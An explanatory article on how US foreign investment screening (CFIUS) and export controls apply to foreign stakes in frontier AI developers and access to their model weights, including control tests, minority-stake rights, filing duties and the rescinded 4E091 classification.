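# Foreign investment screening and who can acquire AI developers and their model weights

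## What investment screening is, and how a stake in a company can lead to its model weights

Foreign investment screening is a government's review of foreign purchases of domestic companies to decide whether they endanger national security. The government may allow a purchase, attach conditions to it, block it, or order the buyer to sell what it has already bought. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury Secretary, reviews deals and advises the President. *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020), a Congressional Research Service report, lists nine Cabinet members on the committee as of 2020. The United Kingdom, the European Union and China also have screening rules.

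Governments designed investment screening regimes with ports, oil fields and chip makers in mind. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day, is a more unusual target because much of its value is in a file containing its model weights. How well screening can protect that file depends on what a copy is worth and how a shareholder might obtain one.

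### Model weights and the value of a copy

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They determine how the model turns an input into an output, and whoever holds the file can run and modify the model without its developer. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already had the weights would need only computing power and the model's architecture, which is its structure before training begins. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). It thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights and could perhaps be inferred from them. Training still costs far more than running a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international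 expert review, puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Copying model weights takes little time or money. RAND estimated that frontier models take up terabytes of storage, and a two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, a competitor with a stolen model can reuse it, train it further or sell access to it at negligible marginal cost. The developer still has its own copy and may not notice that another exists.

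A copy of the weights does not come with the company's training data, staff or next model. Its commercial advantage also fades quickly, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the best models whose weights anyone can download. The copy is therefore nearly as valuable to a competitor as the original for some months, and much less valuable after that. Age matters less for misuse, because the stolen model keeps working as well as it did on the day of the theft. A thief can also remove its safeguards, and faces none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that restrain a developer.

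According to the same review, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though RAND counted one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Because there is no confirmed public case of an investor taking weights, the account below is based on how companies work and on espionage in other industries.

### From a stake to the file

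RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, most of them digital or physical break-ins. In two of them, the attacker instead gains access through the company's own decisions. In an "organizational leverage attack", an adversary makes an investment or a grant that looks innocent and later uses it to force the company to give access, sometimes without the company realising it has been compromised. In "organizationally approved access", some or all of the executives cooperate knowingly, often for money and often in secret. RAND's example of leverage is the US Justice Department's allegation that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, used legitimate business with American firms to steal their trade secrets, though that case concerns a trading partner rather than an owner.

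An owner who controls an AI developer hardly needs leverage to get its model weights, because it can act through the company's management. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2018), which contains the CFIUS statute, defines control as the power, "whether exercised or not exercised", to decide important matters affecting a company. Shareholders with that power choose the directors, who choose the chief executive, who decides who may read the weights and how much to spend on guarding them. RAND recommends, among other protections, interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy its file. But management can quickly relax that policy, and safeguards against insiders work poorly against the person the security team reports to.

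**Board access.** Minority investors have less direct ways to reach the weights. A director, or an observer who attends board meetings without a vote, would not normally receive the weights but can learn where they are stored, which outside firms host them, what the company spends on protecting them and which senior people are unhappy. This information is useful to an intelligence service. According to RAND, recruitment often begins with finding people with access and some vulnerability, and disgruntled employees are among the likelier recruits.

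An investor may ask for **rights to technical information** in good faith, to check the company's claims about its research. These rights can expose the architecture and training methods, which a holder of the weights would want in order to build a successor model. A separate RAND study found these "algorithmic insights" harder to protect than weights, because they are spread across many people. The architecture in particular is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take elsewhere. Congress evidently saw the danger in minority stakes, since a stake without control can come before CFIUS if it carries rights such as access to technical information or a board or observer seat.

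**Integration after closing.** When one company buys the whole of another, it usually merges login systems, email, code repositories and teams. Each step adds people and machines through which somebody could reach the weights. RAND's list of attacks includes exploiting extra copies of sensitive data in less secure places and secondary login routes that are weaker than the main one, and a hurried merger tends to produce both. Connecting the two networks can also give access to an intruder already inside the parent's. RAND's example of an attack through a weak partner is the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which attackers based in China used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to reach tens of millions of records. A parent company's connections to its subsidiary are usually closer than a subcontractor's to its client.

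An investor may also gain access to weights through contracts signed alongside the investment, such as agreements to supply data centres or pay for joint research. A developer has to put its weights on the machines that answer customers' requests. *CloakLM* describes this work as spreading over rented chips, shared data centres and distant locations, with the same file in place across millions of requests. An investor who operates one of those data centres has the file on its premises, however small its shareholding. Hardware that keeps weights encrypted while in use would make them harder to obtain this way. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) places it among the ten most important tasks for the field, which suggests that developers cannot yet rely on it. RAND also describes an investor who promotes a research collaboration with another institution, and the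 collaboration provides legitimate access. CFIUS may require the parties to hand over such side agreements, and integration agreements, when they file a full notice of the deal.

### Hostile and careless acquirers

A hostile acquirer wants a developer's model weights, either for itself or for a government behind it. The best historical parallel is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company and used it to gain access to the classified information of dozens of countries over several decades. Its customers did not know who owned it. The case is an awkward precedent for screening agencies because they may learn very little about a buyer from the name on the share register.

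A careless acquirer doesn't want the weights for itself but protects them badly. It may buy the developer for its revenue, then cut the security team to save money and move the model to a cheaper data centre, all without breaking a law. A third party could then steal the weights. Gekker and colleagues, drawing on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, call for public money to pay for security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Several of the paper's contributors disclose that they work for Irregular, a firm that sells AI security services. But if the paper is even partly right, an owner need not be unusually negligent to spend too little on security. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, standards are already uneven, with some developers committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders,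 while others have made no public commitment.

American law seems better suited to hostile buyers than to careless ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026), CFIUS must assess the threat, the vulnerabilities and the consequences for national security. Threat depends largely on who the buyer is and what it might do, so a careless company from a friendly country would score low on it even if the vulnerability were large. Conditions on a deal, however, probably do more good with a careless buyer, which has no reason to evade them. CFIUS has no authority over the deal if the careless buyer is American.

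### How the American regime grew

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975, amid unease about investment from oil-exporting countries. The Joint Economic Committee's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2006) says he gave it few responsibilities, and the law firm Kirkland's *CFIUS at 50* (2026) describes the early committee as essentially an observer.

In 1987 Fujitsu of Japan gave up its plan to buy Fairchild Semiconductor in the face of fierce opposition from trade and security officials and the American chip industry. Fairchild already had a foreign owner, the French company Schlumberger, as Abdelhady notes in *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment*. Opponents complained that the government had no legal authority to stop a foreigner from investing, and in 1988 Congress provided it. The Exon–Florio Amendment added Section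 721 to the Defense Production Act, allowing the President to prohibit a foreign acquisition on national security grounds. Reagan delegated the reviews to CFIUS.

In 2005 the Chinese state oil company CNOOC bid for the American producer Unocal, and soon afterwards Dubai Ports World tried to take over operations at six US ports. Congress responded with the Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007, which established the committee itself in statute and gave Congress a larger role in overseeing it. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) then extended review to some purchases of land and to certain investments that do not give the investor control. This last change is the most important for AI developers, because a company that raises money by selling minority stakes may never be taken over.

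### Export control and merger control

Export control is one of two other bodies of law that apply to the same companies and are easily confused with investment screening. It governs the transfer of an item, such as a chip, a design or a piece of software, to a foreign destination or recipient, regardless of who owns the exporter. An American developer that sends its weights to a customer abroad may need an export licence, even though it has sold no shares and CFIUS has no investment to review. Conversely, a foreign buyer can acquire a developer and leave all its files where they are. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, discusses a US export control directive that concerns who may have access to frontier models, regardless of who holds the shares.

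Under Section 721, the President can prohibit a deal only after finding that other laws do not protect national security sufficiently. This test leaves out the emergency powers act, on which many sanctions rest. So in principle, a strong export control on weights could weaken the case for blocking a purchase.

Merger control protects competition, so authorities ask whether a combined company could raise prices or shut out rivals. They do not consider the buyer's nationality. A foreign state fund with no AI business would pass easily, though it might be a very dangerous owner of the weights. The same review might block a domestic rival that poses no foreign risk. Competition authorities can also require merging companies to sell a business, but they choose the buyer to protect competition, and that buyer may not have good security.

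### Seeing the deal, acting in time and protecting the weights

To keep model weights from a bad owner, a screening regime must detect the deal, act in time, and impose a remedy that protects the weights.

The Congressional Research Service recounts the case of Jupiter Systems, which makes equipment for displaying many video feeds at once and whose users include the US military. Suirui, a Chinese group, bought Jupiter in 2020 and did not report the purchase. CFIUS asked for a filing in 2024, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui to sell within 120 days. No sale took place, so the Justice Department sued in February 2026, in what was its first lawsuit to enforce such an order. On 26 May 2026 a federal court transferred control of Jupiter to a receiver, a manager answerable to the court. CFIUS used its legal power to review a closed deal, but about six years passed between the purchase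 and the transfer.

The remedy may still be worth having for Jupiter, because much of the danger lay in what a Chinese owner could later do to equipment inside military systems. But a receiver who took over a frontier developer after six years would find the weights in place and could not recover a copy made in the first week. Protection has to come earlier, by keeping the buyer away from the weights until the review is over and, if the deal goes through, by separating ownership from access afterwards. CFIUS has tools for this. Kirkland notes that the committee's report on 2025 mentions proxy agreements for the first time. Under these agreements, a person acceptable to CFIUS exercises the investor's governance rights, and the investor's role becomes passive. This would stop the investor from using control of management to get the weights, but it would not cover a hosting contract with the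 same investor unless CFIUS dealt with that contract as well.

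## Which foreign stakes CFIUS can review

CFIUS can attach conditions to a deal, or advise the President to block it, only if the deal is within its jurisdiction. Part 800 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines that jurisdiction. The Treasury Department rewrote it to carry out FIRRMA, effective 13 February 2020. In most cases, jurisdiction depends on whether the buyer is a foreign person, whether the target is a US business, and whether the deal could give the buyer control. If the deal could not give control, CFIUS can still review it if it is a covered investment, meaning a smaller stake that brings certain rights in a sensitive company.

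Some of the definitions come with short examples about an imaginary Corporation A and Corporation B. The fullest set is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions that are covered control transactions* and the provisions that follow it. None of the examples concerns an AI developer, so they apply to one only by analogy. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), which put the current text in place, states that the examples are for information and do not alter the meaning of the regulations.

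### The buyer and the target

A foreign person is a foreign national, a foreign government, a foreign entity, or any entity that one of these controls or could control. Anyone who is not a US national is a foreign national, including a French engineer who has lived in California for twenty years. A company is a foreign entity if it is organised under foreign law and either has its principal place of business abroad or trades its shares mainly on foreign exchanges, unless it can show that US nationals ultimately own most of its equity. A fund registered in the Cayman Islands but run from San Francisco is therefore not usually a foreign entity, provided it has not told a government that its headquarters are elsewhere.

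A company mostly owned by Americans can still be a foreign person if a foreigner controls it. In one of the regulation's examples, Americans own 55 percent of a company organised and run abroad, but a foreign national among the other shareholders controls it. The American majority keeps the company from being a foreign entity, but it is still a foreign person. In another example, a company is a foreign person because a foreign government has the legal right to appoint its board. CFIUS also has jurisdiction if a foreign company gives money to a US citizen, who buys an American business on its behalf to avoid review, although CFIUS still has to find out about the arrangement.

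A US business is any entity engaged in interstate commerce in the United States, whoever controls it. In the regulation's example, a start-up that has incorporated, registered a domain name, hired people and rented an office is already a US business, so an AI laboratory that had done the same would be one even without a model or customers. A foreign company with no staff or assets in the United States is not a US business, even if it licenses technology to an American company and supports American customers remotely. A French developer that only sold access to its model over the internet would probably not be one either, in which case CFIUS could not review the developer's sale to anyone. If the developer had an American subsidiary, CFIUS could review a change in control of the subsidiary.

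These definitions apply to businesses, so they may not cover a sale of model weights alone. In one example, a foreign company buys only proprietary software from an American company. The software is not a US business, so the purchase is not a control transaction. If the buyer also takes the customer lists, branding, trademarks and domain names, it has bought a business and CFIUS can review the deal. A copy of model weights sold on its own looks much more like the software. The rules on smaller stakes do not cover such a sale either, because they require an "investment" to involve equity. A foreign company could therefore buy the weights without CFIUS review, unless the parties had structured the sale to evade it, and the main legal obstacle would be export control. Licences without equity raise the same problem.

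### Control

Like the statute, the regulation defines control broadly as the power to decide a company's important matters, whether or not the holder uses it. That power can come from a majority of the votes, a dominant minority, board seats, a special share, a contract, or an informal arrangement among shareholders to act together. The regulation lists ten kinds of important matter. Several bear directly on model weights, including the transfer of a company's principal intangible assets, the relocation of its research facilities, its policies on non-public technical information, and the appointment or dismissal of employees with access to sensitive technology. An investor who could decide any of these at an AI developer would have considerable influence over who handles the weights.

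Control has no minimum percentage. The regulation's examples turn on the terms that come with the shares:

| Voting stake | Terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Right to terminate the company's significant contracts | Control |
| 9% | Vetoes over important matters, including dismissal of senior executives | Control |
| 13% | One of seven board seats, plus standard minority protections | No control |
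| 20% | Irrevocable agreement that rules out control, plus two standard protections | No control |
| 50% | Agreement not to use voting or other rights for ten years | Reviewable as a control transaction |

CFIUS can review a deal that *could* result in control, which includes the 50 percent stake because its buyer gets its votes back after ten years. The 20 percent investor, by contrast, has given up control for good. Standard minority protections include the right to block a sale of all or substantially all of the company's assets, to block contracts with the majority owner's affiliates, and to buy more shares to avoid dilution. CFIUS considers other protections case by case. A veto over each licence of a developer's weights is not a standard protection, and it would probably look like control even if the investor held only a few percent.

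Several foreign investors can also control a company together. In the regulation's example, an American owns half of a company and five unrelated foreign investors own a tenth each. The foreign investors control the company if they have an arrangement, even an informal one, to vote as a bloc, but not otherwise. CFIUS also considers whether the investors are agencies of the same foreign state, which could matter if two or three funds belonging to one government joined the same funding round.

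CFIUS can review any transaction that gives a foreign person control of a US business, whatever the business makes. Its authority over a foreign takeover of an AI developer therefore does not depend on how the law classifies model weights. But CFIUS can generally review a buyer's control of a business only once. For example, if it clears a foreign company's direct purchase of 40 percent of an American business, with important rights attached, it has no jurisdiction when the same company buys the remaining 60 percent three years later. This is sensible for a pipeline company, which will be much the same after three years, but an AI developer may grow from a small research group into a developer of frontier models between the two purchases.

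### Minority stakes and the three rights

Since FIRRMA, CFIUS can review a stake that could not lead to control if it is a covered investment. The target has to be a TID US business, where the letters stand for technology, infrastructure and data. A company qualifies if it designs, makes, tests or develops a critical technology, performs certain functions for listed critical infrastructure, or maintains or collects sensitive personal data of US citizens. The deal must also give the investor at least one of three rights:

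1. access to material nonpublic technical information held by the company;
2. a board seat, an observer's place on the board, or the right to nominate a director;
3. involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about the company's critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

A stake of any size can be a covered investment. The regulation gives the example of a foreign company that acquires 4 percent of a critical technology manufacturer and the right to send an observer to its board meetings. The investment would also be covered if, instead of having an observer, the investor had to be consulted before the manufacturer licensed its technology to others. Involvement in substantive decisions covers advising a decision-maker, sitting on a committee that makes the decisions, and helping to choose the employees who make them. Substantive decisions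 include those about research budgets, strategic partnerships and cybersecurity protocols.

For an AI developer, the board right is the broadest of the three. It applies to any TID US business, whatever the director or observer would learn in meetings. The rights to information and involvement cover only certain subject matter, which may not include model weights.

### What counts as technical information

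Under section 800.232, material nonpublic technical information includes any information, including processes, techniques and methods, that is unavailable to the public and "necessary to design, fabricate, develop, test, produce, or manufacture a critical technology". It also covers nonpublic knowledge of the design, location or operation of listed critical infrastructure, including its vulnerabilities. It excludes financial information about a company's performance.

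Two examples show which information counts. In the first, an investor with 4 percent of a software company gets the source code for a control system on an oil pipeline that can carry 600,000 barrels a day. The code counts because the control system is on the infrastructure list. In the second, a fund with 5 percent of a critical technology developer receives a message when the company completes a demonstration prototype. The message contains no technical detail, so it does not count.

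Secret and extremely valuable information can therefore fall outside the definition of material nonpublic technical information. If model weights are not a critical technology, which depends mainly on US export control lists, they meet the definition only if they are necessary to make something else that is. The same goes for the architecture and the training methods. Suppose a developer is a TID US business on other grounds, and a foreign investor buys 5 percent of it with no board seat but a contractual right to inspect the model file. On the wording of section 800.232, CFIUS might have no authority over the deal. It would clearly have authority over an investor with 1 percent and a silent observer on the board, though the observer would normally learn much less.

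Treasury did not write the definition with weights in mind. An investor who negotiated access to them would often want a board seat as well. Adding weights to the right export control list would also close the gap. Until then, the information right protects weights, a developer's most valuable asset, less well than the source code of a pipeline controller.

### Personal data as a basis for jurisdiction

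An AI developer can be a TID US business because of the personal data it holds on its users. Under the regulation, identifiable data in certain categories count as sensitive if the company has held or collected them on more than one million people at any point in the previous twelve months. A company below that number also qualifies if it has a demonstrated aim of exceeding it and the data are an integrated part of its main product. No minimum applies if the company tailors its products to US agencies with national security responsibilities, for example by making a special model for the Defense Department.

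Having a million users counts only if the data are in a listed category. The category for private messages applies to communications between users of a service that exists largely to let people talk to one another, not to conversations with a chatbot. The health category fits better because it covers any data on a person's physical, mental or psychological condition, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses and state of mind. The list also includes precise location from a mobile app, face and voice templates, and financial data that could reveal hardship.

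The counts for different categories of data are added together. In one example, a company exceeds the threshold because it has financial data on 400,000 people and health data on another 700,000. Deleting data does not necessarily help. In another example, a company exceeds the threshold even though it keeps location data on only 200,000 customers when it files, because it collected such data on more than a million during the previous year. Anonymised data still count if a party to the deal can work out whom they describe. A developer with a popular consumer chatbot would have difficulty staying under the threshold.

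Such a developer is a TID US business whether or not its weights are a critical technology, so a deal that gives a foreign investor a board or observer seat is reviewable. So is a deal that gives the investor a say in how the developer stores users' health data. A say in where the developer stores its weights makes a deal reviewable only if the weights are a critical technology, even though the same security team may look after both. Once a deal is reviewable, these definitions don't limit the committee to the risk that made it so, and it could also examine the danger to the weights.

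This basis is weaker for a laboratory that has raised a lot of money but has not yet released a product. The regulation does cover some companies at that stage. In its example, a mapping start-up with few subscribers qualifies because it tells potential investors that it will have more than a million within two years and because location data are part of what it sells. A laboratory planning a health assistant might qualify in the same way. One planning to sell coding tools to businesses probably would not. If it also had no critical technology, a foreign investor could take a board seat and CFIUS would have no authority to review the investment.

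CFIUS officials are already interested in the data that developers train on, not only the data they collect from users. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads CFIUS, said in June 2026 that in biotechnology the committee asks whether companies train models on personal data that someone could use to cause harm. He also mentioned the risks of data centres, according to MLex (2026).

### Passive stakes, loans and convertible notes

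CFIUS does not treat a deal as a control transaction if it leaves the foreign person with 10 percent or less of the votes and is solely for passive investment. Both conditions must be met, although people sometimes call this a 10 percent safe harbour. A passive investor must have no intention of exercising control, no rights that would amount to control, none of the three rights that make a covered investment, and no other purpose. It must also behave accordingly. Buying 7 percent on the open market to earn a return qualifies, but buying 5 percent with one of eleven board seats does not. A stake above 10 percent with none of the three rights is still not a covered investment, and CFIUS can review it only if it could give control.

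Whether CFIUS can review a stake does not depend on its price. Ten percent of a developer worth $500 billion would cost $50 billion, and its owner could be entirely passive on paper. The company might still listen carefully to a shareholder whose money it needed for its next training run. CFIUS could argue that this influence is control by "other means", a phrase in the definition of control, but it would need evidence that the investor had power over actual decisions. General goodwill towards a large investor would hardly be enough.

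A passive stake can become reviewable if the investor later gains new rights, even if it buys no more shares. For example, a foreign company owns 10 percent of a TID US business with no special rights. If the business later expands its board and lets the investor appoint a director, that change in rights counts as a deal that CFIUS can review.

A foreign loan to a US business is not reviewable by itself, even if the lender takes security over the company's assets. In the regulation's example, a loan to a TID US business becomes a covered investment because the lender also gets a share of dividends and one of fifteen board seats. If a loan takes the form of convertible notes, CFIUS disregards the future shares until conversion is close, provided that conversion depends on an event outside the investor's control and the number of shares can't yet be determined. But if the investor can choose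 after six months to convert its notes into half the company, CFIUS may consider that half from the beginning. Otherwise, a foreign investor in an AI start-up might call its money a loan until the company became valuable.

### Investment funds with foreign money

In a typical investment fund, a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners supply most of the money. Under the regulation, control depends on who makes the decisions. In one example, two limited partners own 49 percent each and the general partner owns 2 percent but has sole authority, so only the general partner controls the fund. If each limited partner could veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards, all three would control it. On this reasoning, a fund organised in Delaware whose American general partner has sole authority is not a foreign person, even if foreign investors supplied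 98 percent of its money. It could buy an AI developer outright without CFIUS review, unless it was structured to evade that review.

Limited partners often sit on a fund's advisory committee, which might look like involvement in its companies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific clarification for investment funds*, a committee seat does not turn a foreign limited partner's indirect stake into a covered investment if the arrangement meets several conditions:

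- an American general partner has exclusive management of the fund;
- the committee cannot approve or block investments, or the general partner's decisions about the companies in the fund;
- the limited partner cannot control the fund, for instance by dismissing the general partner or setting its pay on its own;
- the limited partner gets no material nonpublic technical information, and none of the other rights that make a covered investment.

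These conditions are reasonably good at keeping limited partners away from decisions, but less good at keeping them away from the weights, because the condition on information uses the definition in section 800.232. If the weights are not a critical technology, a general partner could tell a foreign limited partner how a developer trains its models without losing the rule's protection. The conditions are also the same for every foreign investor, whether a Norwegian pension fund or a Chinese state fund.

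### Excepted investors

The only exception based on nationality is for investors from the countries CFIUS lists as excepted foreign states, which are Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CFIUS chose the other three in 2020 and added New Zealand in January 2022. It says it chose the original three because they share intelligence with the United States and their defence industries are integrated with America's. Each country must also maintain its own robust system for screening foreign investment.

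A company based in London must still meet several conditions to be an excepted investor. The company and each of its parents must be organised, and have their principal place of business, in an excepted state or the United States. At least three quarters of the directors and observers on its board must be nationals only of those countries. Every foreign shareholder with 10 percent or more must come from an excepted state or, if it is a company, from an excepted state or the United States, so a British fund in which an Emirati state company held 15 percent would not qualify. Owners from those countries must hold a majority of a listed company and at least 80 percent of an unlisted one. An investor can also lose the status because of its record, for example if it has broken an agreement with CFIUS in the previous five years.

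CFIUS can withdraw the exception retrospectively if, within three years of the deal, the investor moves its headquarters or changes its board so that it no longer meets the tests. A change in the investor's shareholders is not a listed ground for withdrawal, but the new shareholder's own investment may be reviewable if it gains access to the American company. In one example, a company that is not excepted owns 3 percent of an excepted investor, which buys 4 percent of a TID US business. CFIUS can review the deal because both will have access to the business's technical information.

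An excepted investor can take 4 percent of a critical technology manufacturer and appoint a board observer without the stake being a covered investment. CFIUS can still review the investor's purchase of the whole manufacturer. The exception therefore takes only minority stakes out of CFIUS's jurisdiction, but AI developers usually raise money by selling such stakes. It may also free an investor from mandatory filing requirements. An investor qualifies based on where it comes from and whether it has obeyed the rules, regardless of its cybersecurity. An excepted Canadian fund that was careless with confidential board papers about a developer's security could keep its seat, and CFIUS would have no authority over the stake.

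Investors from other allies, such as Japan, France and Germany, have no exception, but they may benefit from the Known Investor Program, a faster route through review that Treasury announced in May 2025. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), the proposed criteria concern an investor's history with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties or "Adversary Countries", and are not formally limited to particular countries. These investors' deals would still be subject to review, since the programme changes neither the committee's jurisdiction nor its national security standards, according to Debevoise's *CFIUS Modernization* (2026).

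## When a filing is compulsory, and whether model weights count as critical technology

Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary. An investor in a deal that CFIUS can review can usually close without reporting it, though CFIUS may ask about it later. FIRRMA made filing compulsory for some deals involving TID US businesses, and parties who fail to file face penalties. The parties must file if a largely state-owned buyer takes a large enough stake, or if the company has a critical technology that it would need a licence to export to the buyer. For an AI developer, the licence test depends mostly on the legal status of its model weights, which has changed twice since January 2025.

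### State-owned buyers

Both tests are in section 800.401 of the CFIUS regulations (eCFR, *Mandatory declarations*). The parties must file if a foreign person acquires a "substantial interest" in a TID US business and a foreign government has a substantial interest in that foreign person. Under section 800.244, this means that the buyer acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in the American company and the government holds at least 49 percent of the votes in the buyer.

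National and regional governments of the same country count together, so a buyer in which a ministry held 30 percent and a province held 20 percent would meet the 49 percent threshold. In a chain of companies, CFIUS treats an owner with at least half the votes as if it held all of them. If a state owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 55 percent of the buyer, the state's interest therefore counts as 100 percent, rather than the 33 percent found by multiplying the two, and the parties must file. If a general partner runs an investment fund, only the government's share of the general partner counts, so a sovereign fund could supply 90 percent of the money as a limited partner without meeting the test.

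The 25 percent threshold does not account for the rights that come with the shares, so a state fund that bought 24 percent of a developer and took two board seats would not meet it. A quarter of a developer worth $100 billion costs $25 billion, so the test is more likely to apply to the purchase of a young laboratory than to an investment in a leading one. It does not apply to the governments of the four excepted foreign states.

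### The export licence test

The licence test has no minimum stake. It applies to any covered transaction involving a company that makes, designs, tests or develops a critical technology, if the company would need American authorisation to export that technology to the investor. Even if no export is planned, the parties treat the investor as the end user and check whether the export rules would require a licence for the investor's home country. A foreign investor with 4 percent and a board observer seat might therefore have to file, while a passive investor with 9 percent would not.

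A filing can also be compulsory because the technology needs a licence for someone who holds 25 percent or more of the votes in the investor. In one of the regulation's examples, a company based in Country F buys an American manufacturer whose technology needs no licence for Country F. A national of Country G owns 25 percent of the buyer, and the technology does need a licence for Country G, so the parties must file. Another example still depends on whether the American company designs its technology for certain industries. The rule itself no longer includes that test, so a reader who relied on the example could wrongly conclude that no filing was due.

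Export law has many licence exceptions, which let a company export a controlled item without applying for a licence, but only three can excuse a CFIUS filing. The encryption exception is probably the most useful of the three to a software company. Encryption software that a company writes itself can be a critical technology, because the Commerce Department controls much of it for national security reasons. If the investor and the software are eligible for the encryption exception, the parties need not file. The company must already have met any conditions that the exception sets before an export, even if it does not plan to export.

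An AI developer with its own encryption software could therefore be a TID US business, and CFIUS could review a foreign investor's board seat there even if the investor did not have to file. But for the investor to avoid filing on this basis, every critical technology that would need a licence must qualify for one of the three exceptions. If the export rules also required a licence for the developer's model weights, the exception for its encryption software would not be enough on its own.

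There are several other exceptions to the licence test:

- An excepted investor, such as a qualifying British company, need not file when it buys control.
- A fund need not file if an American general partner manages it exclusively and its foreign limited partners meet the conditions on advisory committees.
- A foreign investor need not file if it holds its stake through a company with a valid US security clearance and an approved agreement to limit foreign influence.

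The exception for funds does not cover a foreign limited partner who gets access to the American company's technical information. In the regulation's example, the fund's own investment needs no filing, but the limited partner's indirect stake requires one.

### The 30-day deadline

The parties must file at least 30 days before they complete the deal. They can submit either a short-form declaration or a full notice. They may close sooner if CFIUS tells them in writing that it has finished with the case or cannot reach a conclusion from the declaration. If CFIUS rejects the filing or lets the parties withdraw it, they generally have to wait 30 days after resubmitting it before closing.

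A compulsory filing therefore ensures that CFIUS sees the deal before the buyer has the shares, which helps when the asset is a file that takes a few hours to copy. CFIUS may not have reached a decision by then, though. As the rule is worded, parties who filed on time may close after 30 days even if the committee still has doubts, unless CFIUS uses its other powers to stop them.

### What counts as a critical technology

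CFIUS does not keep its own list of critical technologies. Section 800.215 of its regulations, which follows the definition in FIRRMA, refers to lists and controls that other agencies maintain:

- weapons and other defence articles and services on the State Department's munitions list;
- items on the Commerce Control List, which covers civilian goods, software and know-how with possible military uses, if Commerce controls them for certain reasons, such as national security, missile proliferation or regional stability;
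- certain nuclear equipment, materials and facilities;
- certain dangerous pathogens and toxins;
- "emerging and foundational technologies" that Commerce controls under 50 U.S.C. 4817, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Many ordinary items are on the Commerce Control List only for anti-terrorism reasons, and those are not critical technologies. The last category exists because older lists may miss new technologies. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act and FIRRMA in the same defence bill, and expected Commerce to identify and control such technologies.

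None of these categories mentions AI. Whether model weights are a critical technology depends on how Commerce treats them under its export rules, so Commerce can create or remove a duty to file with CFIUS without any action by CFIUS.

### Classification 4E091

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It mainly concerned exports of AI chips, but it also added model weights to the Commerce Control List under a new classification, 4E091. According to a summary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, the classification covered closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights, if they were trained with 10^26 or more operations (individual calculations). The rule also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open ones, so a model could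 in principle stop being controlled if someone else published the weights of a more powerful one.

Exporters needed a licence for every destination. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists 18 destinations, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, for which BIS would normally approve applications. BIS would normally refuse applications for the rest. The control also applied to models trained abroad in facilities built around American AI chips.

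BIS imposed the control for regional stability, one of the reasons listed in the CFIUS definition. A developer with weights above the threshold therefore had a critical technology and was a TID US business, whatever personal data it held. Because the licence requirement applied worldwide, almost any foreign investor who wanted a board seat or access to technical information would have had to file, apart from excepted investors and qualifying funds.

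The rule's main compliance date was 15 May 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had told BIS's enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). But according to an article in the National Law Review, the licence requirement for weights was still in the Code of Federal Regulations more than a year later, and BIS could have revived it without a new rule or any notice.

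In May 2026, GAO concluded that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, a rule cannot take effect until the agency has submitted it. But GAO cannot compel an agency to follow its opinions, and BIS did not start enforcing the control.

For about eighteen months, this left investors unsure whether they had to file. Kessler had instructed export enforcement officials, but CFIUS is a separate body with its own filing rule. That rule depends on whether the technology would require an export licence, and the text of the export regulations still required one. A developer's lawyers could reply that a requirement the government has publicly abandoned has no practical force, and CFIUS would have looked unreasonable if it had penalised an investor who relied on Commerce's announcement. Even so, a cautious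 foreign investor taking a board seat at a frontier developer had good reason to file. CFIUS keeps filings confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many did.

### The November 2026 rescission

BIS's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, removed classification 4E091, and no general entry for model weights has replaced it. The rule rescinds the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, and BIS says it never enforced those regulations. The rule also amends part 774 of the export regulations, which contains the Commerce Control List. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists 4E091 among the items removed, along with the provision on models trained abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also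 reports the removal of 4E091, but notes that BIS kept some parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that concern chips.

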